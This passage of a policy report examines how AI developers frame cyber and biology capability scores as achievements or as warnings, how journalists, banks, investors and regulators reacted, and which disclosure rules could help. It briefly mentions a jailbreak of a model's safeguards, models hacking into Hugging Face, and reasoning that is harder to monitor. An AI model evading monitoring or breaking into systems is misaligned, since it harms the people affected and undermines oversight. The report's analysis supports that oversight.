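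One objection is that the six-week training delay was short and that smaller-scale research continued during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a serious objection to the delay as a safety measure, but a weaker one to Anthropic's sincerity, which depends on what the company gave up and not on how much the world gained. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up, because they don't know whether the training run would otherwise have started on time.

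The pause on releases is easier to judge, because customers will notice if no new model arrives. It is probably also more expensive, since every month without a new model gives them a reason to try OpenAI's. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to continue the pause once press coverage declined.

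## Which reading reaches buyers, the press and governments?

Business buyers mostly hear the scores presented as achievements, while financial regulators focus on the danger. Journalists report one reading or both, depending partly on what the developer's announcement emphasizes and partly on who reads their outlet. Investors in security companies have treated AI models' strong hacking skills mainly as news about competition. The evidence about regulators is solid because they publish their warnings and their instructions to banks, but the evidence about the press and buyers is mostly individual articles and anecdotes.

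### Press coverage of two launches

When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, at least two trade outlets repeated its ProtocolQA score of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for people. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reported the better-than-human result in its headline and the scores in its first paragraph. It also reported that the drug company Novo Nordisk had cut a documentation job from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* (McKay) gave the same scores and noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it ran the test.

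Neither writer mentioned that Anthropic also used ProtocolQA to assess weapons risk. They could easily have missed it, since Anthropic had disclosed this use three weeks earlier in the underlying model's system card and left it out of the launch post. McKay had good reason to doubt the method, but that doubt would have led readers to ask whether the score was less impressive than it looked, not whether it was worrying.

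Fortune's February 2026 story on GPT-5.3-Codex gave both readings. Its headline begins *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* and ends with a warning about "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" (Goldman, 2026). Goldman reported that OpenAI was delaying full access for developers and reserving the riskiest uses for vetted security professionals. She included the model's danger rating but not its CTF score, which OpenAI had listed in the launch post. The trade outlets had reported a number without connecting it to danger.

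Later descriptions of the rating also understated OpenAI's uncertainty. The company had treated the model as High because it could no longer rule that level out. Sam Altman then wrote on X that it was the first model that "hits" High, and Goldman explained that this meant OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm. She did quote the company's statement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, so a careful reader could still have noticed the uncertainty.

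These three articles are examples rather than a representative sample, and they cover different companies and subjects for different readers. The simplest explanation for the contrast is that OpenAI put its warning in the launch post and Anthropic didn't.

That can't be the whole explanation, because journalists covering the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September opened their stories differently. In Fortune, Forlini (2026) began with the model's ability to operate a computer and listed "defensive cybersecurity" among its other skills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that computer use was a particularly important part of what was new. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), written for software developers, put the rating in its headline. Fadilpašić (2026) combined the two readings with some sarcasm in *OpenAI warns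 about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, whose full headline adds that the company "releases it anyway".

Fortune put the danger in its headline when OpenAI's rating was High, but opened its story with office skills when the rating was Critical. Different reporters wrote the two stories, which may fully explain the difference.

People can also read a warning label as a sign of achievement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a note from the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, called the launch a big one for OpenAI because Astra was its first model with critical cyber capability.

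### How much do journalists rely on the announcement?

The best evidence comes from health news. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. An example would be a press release saying that coffee prevents strokes when the paper reported only that people who drink more coffee have fewer strokes.

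News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so:

| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. A scientist might have exaggerated to both the press office and the reporter. But copying is a plausible explanation, and *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the association remained strong in later years. It also found that the share of sampled press releases that overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted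 wide publicity. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

Anthropic's presentation of its ProtocolQA score resembles a press release that leaves out a caveat, since Anthropic didn't exaggerate the score. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that news stories were far more likely to contain a caveat if the press release had one, and that caveats didn't reduce the amount of coverage. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic could have mentioned the weapons testing in October without getting less coverage.

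The findings probably apply well to trade outlets that publish short reports on launch day, but less well to the biggest launches, where reporters attend briefings and outside experts comment within hours. A warning about hacking or biological weapons is also more newsworthy than a caveat about a diet study, so journalists may print it even if the developer puts it near the end.

### Do people react to the wording itself?

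In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth found that people rated the same ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when people tasted the beef. Coglode's *Framing*, a summary of the study for designers, gives the sample as 96 people, half of whom saw each label.

The experiment applies only partly here, because a launch post and a system card rarely give the same fact in different words. Readers can work out that beef that is 25% fat is 75% lean, but they couldn't work out OpenAI's Critical rating from a perfect score on ExploitBench. A reader who is impressed by the score and alarmed by the rating may be responding sensibly to two different facts. A closer equivalent would show all readers the same exploit score, headed "Cyber defence" for half of them and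 "Cyber risk" for the rest.

A programmer can try a new model for an afternoon and find out whether it codes as well as its score suggests, but she can't test its effect on crime that way. Users may therefore recognize an exaggerated advertisement sooner than an exaggerated warning.

More recently, Hoes and Gilardi tested messages about AI directly in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which is evidence against Richard Seymour's claim that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. The headlines were about AI in general, though,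 and people answered soon after reading them. The experiments don't show how a customer or an official would respond to a test score.

### Business buyers

The evidence about buyers is mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from banks. *New model?* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026), a newsletter on AI in banking, described the industry's response a week after Astra's launch as a shrug. Simon Villani, lead AI engineer at the Australian bank ANZ, wrote that Astra sometimes seemed remarkable and 20 minutes later was "confidently disappearing down some dumb rabbit hole". The newsletter reported that Astra gained points on one test of office skills, lost about as many on a similar one, and cost 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol to run on such tasks.

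Mousavizadeh and Ayles judged Astra by its price and its usefulness for paperwork, and didn't mention the Critical rating. They also reported that OpenAI's share of the AI uses publicly announced by 50 banks had fallen 15% over the previous year. The figure is weak evidence about Astra, which had been out for a week, and it excludes uses the banks keep private. But it suggests that a year of rising scores had not been enough to win these customers.

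Some advice for buyers includes both readings. The analyst's note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reported that Astra beat its rivals on most of OpenAI's own comparisons, was the first OpenAI model past the Critical threshold, and had reasoning that was harder to monitor than before.

Banks responded very differently to Claude Mythos Preview in April. They were possible victims as well as customers, and the warning gave them a reason to want the product. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that the chief executives of large US banks had confirmed they were working with a test version. An executive at a bank without access said the danger was "obviously serious" if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. The bank was asking Anthropic for a look at the model.

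### Investors

Investors changed their view within weeks on whether a model that finds flaws makes security companies more or less necessary. Barchart recorded falls in several security stocks in March, when news of Mythos leaked, though the whole market fell that day because of geopolitical worries. Parameter (2026) reported that shares in two of Anthropic's launch partners rose sharply on the day of the official announcement. Oninvest (2026) found that stocks barely reacted a week later to GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's security model at the time.

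| News | Share price changes |
|---|---|
| Leak about Mythos, March 2026 | CrowdStrike −6%, Zscaler −5.6%, SentinelOne −5.6% |
| Mythos Preview and its partners announced, 7 April | CrowdStrike +6.2%, Palo Alto Networks +4.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, early trading on 15 April | CrowdStrike +0.2%, Palo Alto Networks −0.5% |

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had just gained access to the model, so the rise in their shares on 7 April may reflect the partnership more than the danger. It also doesn't represent the whole industry. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared security shares with what movements in the Nasdaq 100 would have predicted. By that measure, a number of security companies lost value sharply with the announcement.

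The fall is revealing because a more dangerous world should increase demand for security products. Aldasoro and colleagues noted that many people put it down to fear that AI would make existing products obsolete. They also offered a more benign explanation, that companies might use the new models to defend themselves. In both cases, investors read the model's skill as an achievement that would help defenders and therefore hurt rival sellers, although Anthropic had presented it as a warning.

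By September the commercial reading was explicit. The day after Astra's launch, Dow Jones' *OpenAI Has Launched GPT-6 Astra. These Stocks Will Benefit* listed OpenAI partners that might gain. These price movements are not strong evidence, because many other things affect a share price on any given day.

### Central banks and financial regulators

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources, reported that they wanted banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders that Friday. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, so Bessent and Powell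 probably weren't reacting to the news coverage.

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos Preview back "until our officials have figured everything out". If that is accurate, Anthropic withheld the model partly by arrangement with the government, so the decision is weaker evidence that the company believed its own warning.

Test scores reached central banks mainly through AISI, the UK government's testing body, rather than through the developers. Aldasoro and colleagues cited AISI's pass rates on expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks as a sign of growing danger. They gave 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, and said that GPT-5.5 "performed even better". Earlier figures put Mythos Preview ahead, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the two models with confidence.

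Besides using test scores, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the computing for a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with several other leading models, and as little as $50 with the cheapest. These estimates assume that each model processes the same amount of text, so they don't show that a cheap model would succeed. They also reported that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. They concluded that AI helps both attackers and defenders but may favour attackers, who need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system.

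The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, was more alarmed. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it relied on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, or about 11 steps, whereas the newest could finish it. The ESRB predicted a "decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers".

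According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the accompanying warning of 7 July described the models as able to carry out full-scale cyberattacks autonomously. That description goes further than AISI's results, which came from networks without defenders. The ESRB's longer note is more cautious and acknowledges that there was little data on the models' real-world performance.

In response to the warning, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) told the banks it supervises to submit action plans by 31 October. It asked them to replace outdated technology, add layers of defence and improve their plans for recovering from an attack. It also postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September to February. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if the models were less dangerous than the ESRB thought, so the ECB's response doesn't depend much on the exact scores.

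Financial regulators issued another round of warnings shortly before Astra's release on 3 September, so the launch can't have prompted them. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* lists statements from Australian regulators in the previous week, then from Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, and then from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on 2 September. Bailey, writing to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, complained that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of such models.

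Banks therefore heard both readings in the same fortnight. Their regulators warned them about models that could break into their systems, while the banking newsletter discussed whether Astra was worth its price. A bank's security chief and the colleague who buys its office software could both have been well informed about the same model, yet have learned such different things that they had little to discuss.

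### The export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the strongest government reaction of the year, and it was not a response to a score. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

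Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, so the reported figure of 18 days is correct for the controls. Customers were without Fable 5 for about 19 days, until 1 July. A group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

The trigger was the Amazon researchers' method of getting past Fable's safeguards. A high capability score mattered only indirectly, because a hole in the safeguards would have worried nobody if the model had been poor at hacking. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release by any developer. The objection has some force, since every developer's safeguards have had holes. The government could reply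 that a hole matters more as the model becomes more capable.

Officials never fully explained their reasoning. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) mentioned a possible concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but treated this as unconfirmed because the sources were anonymous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government. Anthropic also said the Commerce Department's own AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's technical staff were less worried than the order implied, but the only account of their opinion comes from Anthropic, the company they were testing.

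In Europe, the controls strengthened both readings. The ESRB dated its warning 25 June, when nobody outside the United States could use either model. It described the models as a threat to European banks, but also complained that those banks couldn't count on getting them for their own defence. It warned that access could become "a source of geopolitical leverage". When the ESRB published the note in July, the text still described Project Glasswing as effectively halted, although the US government had already lifted the controls.

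## Which reporting rules would let readers check both readings?

Existing reporting standards and laws apply mainly to system cards and reports for regulators. They can help readers check a developer's warning, but they require little in the launch post, where many buyers first see the score. Linking the launch post to the system card would be easy, but checking the developer's figures is harder because someone else has to repeat the test.

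### STREAM

STREAM is a detailed checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which ask a developer to report:

- who might misuse the skill and how, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks it;
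- how many questions the test has, what form the answers take, and how graders marked them;
- which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards, tools and prompts;
- the scores, with margins of error and the number of runs;
- how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison;
- what the developer concluded, what results would have changed its mind, and how long its staff had to consider them before release.

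Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. For example, a developer earns half a point for stating whether a test could provide strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. For the full point, it must also give the relevant range of scores and state whether it chose that range before testing. Developers can leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

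These rules would, for example, add expert scores to OpenAI's June 2026 system card, which reports GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 36.4% on open-ended ProtocolQA without them. The card doesn't meet STREAM's criteria for human comparisons because STREAM counts only what is in the document itself.

OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't fill the gap. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who compare each model only with other models can overlook how capable all of them have become.

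Reporting a margin of error would also change how readers see the score. If the test had 108 questions, as it did in February, the 95% margin is roughly nine points either way, so the model's underlying ability could correspond to a score from about 27% to 45%. That range includes the median expert score of 42%.

STREAM also asks which tools the model had. That matters here because OpenAI has run this test both with and without web search.

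The single-document rule helps only people who read the system card. A developer could earn full marks for its card and still advertise its best score in a launch post without giving any settings, threshold or warning. STREAM would not have required Anthropic to tell scientists who read about Claude's 0.83 on ProtocolQA that the company also used the test to assess weapons risk.

The first version of STREAM doesn't cover hacking tests, although McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly simple to extend. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test.

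### Two surveys of what developers disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is both a paper and an online tool that brings together test results from many sources. The paper reports a review of 52 papers on good testing practice and interviews with 12 people who run AI tests or use the results. The tool checks whether outsiders could rerun a test, how well the test is documented, who reported each score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

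For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

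These figures cover AI tests in general and may exaggerate the problem. A developer might have reported a setting in a footnote that was left out of the database, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. But a reader who doubts a score will usually find no second result to compare it with.

The tool's plain-language mode, meant for officials and other non-specialists, reduces the scoring rule to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". For an exploit-writing test, that sentence is accurate but omits that a higher score can mean more danger, which is what an official most needs to know. The mode also has space for the benchmark's risks and main caveat, where the warning could go.

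Developers can also use their safety frameworks to promise disclosure in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The leading companies did better on sharing test results: Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. But all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

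The grades measure what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment by Google DeepMind to publish test results. Yet the company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered biology and hacking tests, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. xAI, the developer of Grok, had committed to sharing results but released Grok 4 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and then published one in August 2025. The grades are also partly out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten the framework that the study assessed.

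### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties on risk reporting apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The text is available in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of:

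- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took under its safety framework.

A system card can serve as this report. The law doesn't specifically require test settings, margins of error or human baselines, so a developer could comply and still leave readers unable to check a score. The developer can also remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years.

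SB 53 comes closest to regulating marketing where it bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban isn't limited to official reports, so on a plain reading it also covers launch posts and interviews.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill, defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's expert-level help with weapons is enough to qualify, but hacking qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. So a company that advertises a perfect exploit-writing score is probably not making a claim about catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. A statement that the model posed no serious danger would be harder to defend if the company's own tests suggested otherwise.

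Honest mistakes are also exempt if the statement was reasonable at the time. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Stelling and colleagues give the final maximum as $1 million per violation. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The exemption reduces that incentive, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to say nothing.

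The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice relies more on reports to a regulator. The Code applies only to companies that sign it, and gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect it to be used (Measure 7.1), and describe all their security mitigations (Measure 7.3). They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Measure 9.3).

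None of these duties covers what a company tells its customers. An official at the AI Office could compare a developer's report with its launch post, but a customer who sees only the launch post has nothing to compare it with.

Other American states have followed California. Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had also passed a law on transparency and safety frameworks by October 2026.

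In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, linked the request to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September.

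Some of SB 53's details may still change. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) discussed the choices California still faced in implementing the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

### Four possible rules

Using the same test settings in the launch post and the system card would have prevented the confusion over GPT-5.3-Codex's capture-the-flag results. The main objection to requiring this is that buyers and safety teams need different settings, such as one attempt or twelve.

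Developers could report both the single-attempt score and the 12-attempt score in the document that presents the result as an achievement and in the one that presents it as a warning. This needn't require more testing, because a single-attempt score can be calculated from the same runs as a 12-attempt score.

If a developer fixes a threshold before testing, it can't quietly decide what a score means after seeing it. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would lead to more tests. Such commitments seem to be rare. Ghosh and colleagues included a field for them in their database, and it was empty for every benchmark.

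A fixed threshold can be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may partly reflect memorised answers, so a developer that had promised to act on that score alone could have reached the right rating for a bad reason. STREAM lets developers change their interpretation if they disclose the change, which seems sensible because readers can then judge the reason for it. A developer could also choose a threshold that its model is sure to stay below, so an outside body should see the threshold before the test.

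The easiest remedy is to link each advertised score to its risk interpretation. With such a link, readers of Anthropic's October post could have learned that ProtocolQA was also part of a weapons assessment. Few people would follow the link, so the launch post should also give the main point of the risk interpretation in a sentence.

The more serious objection is that the warning might become another advertisement. Standard wording would help, because "OpenAI also uses this test to assess cyber risk" is much harder to boast about than "our most dangerous model yet". Some customers will still be impressed by a Critical rating, however plainly the company announces it. But a required sentence would at least stop companies from omitting the warning for legal reasons or tailoring it to each audience.

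Outside replication is the only one of the four rules that means readers don't have to take the developer's word for the score. It also takes the most resources. Testers need time, computing power and access to a model before release, and for biological tests they may need material that nobody should publish. Government institutes could handle such material and release only their conclusions, much as STREAM suggests. To limit the work, they could repeat only the tests that decide a safety rating and those behind any dangerous-capability score at the top of a company's launch post.

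Replicating a test confirms the score but doesn't show what the score means. A rerun of ExploitBench on Astra would probably have produced another score near 100%, which would still have included memorised answers. The testers would also need to be free to publish a disappointing result, and none of the 12 companies in the framework study had promised that.

It would be cheaper to start with the link and the shared settings, and to add replication for the scores that matter most.

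 A company could print the following disclosure for an invented model, Heron 3, in both its launch post and its system card:

> Heron 3 solved 62% of 50 professional CTF challenges with one attempt and 80% within five, with margins of error of about 13 and 11 points. It had command-line tools, no web search and two hours per attempt, and the company tested a version without refusals or filters. Under the same conditions, Heron 2 scored 34% with one attempt and 52% within five. Twelve professional security testers each tried ten of the challenges once, with the same time limit, and their median score was 60%. Before testing, the company told an outside testing body that a score below 60% within five attempts would rule out its High level for cyber risk. Heron 3 scored above that, so the company treats it as High, although the score doesn't prove that the model has reached that level. The public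 version refuses to write working exploits, but security teams can apply for access with fewer restrictions. The challenges had no active defenders, so the score doesn't show whether Heron 3 could break into a well-defended network. It also doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner, or whether defenders would gain more from it than attackers.
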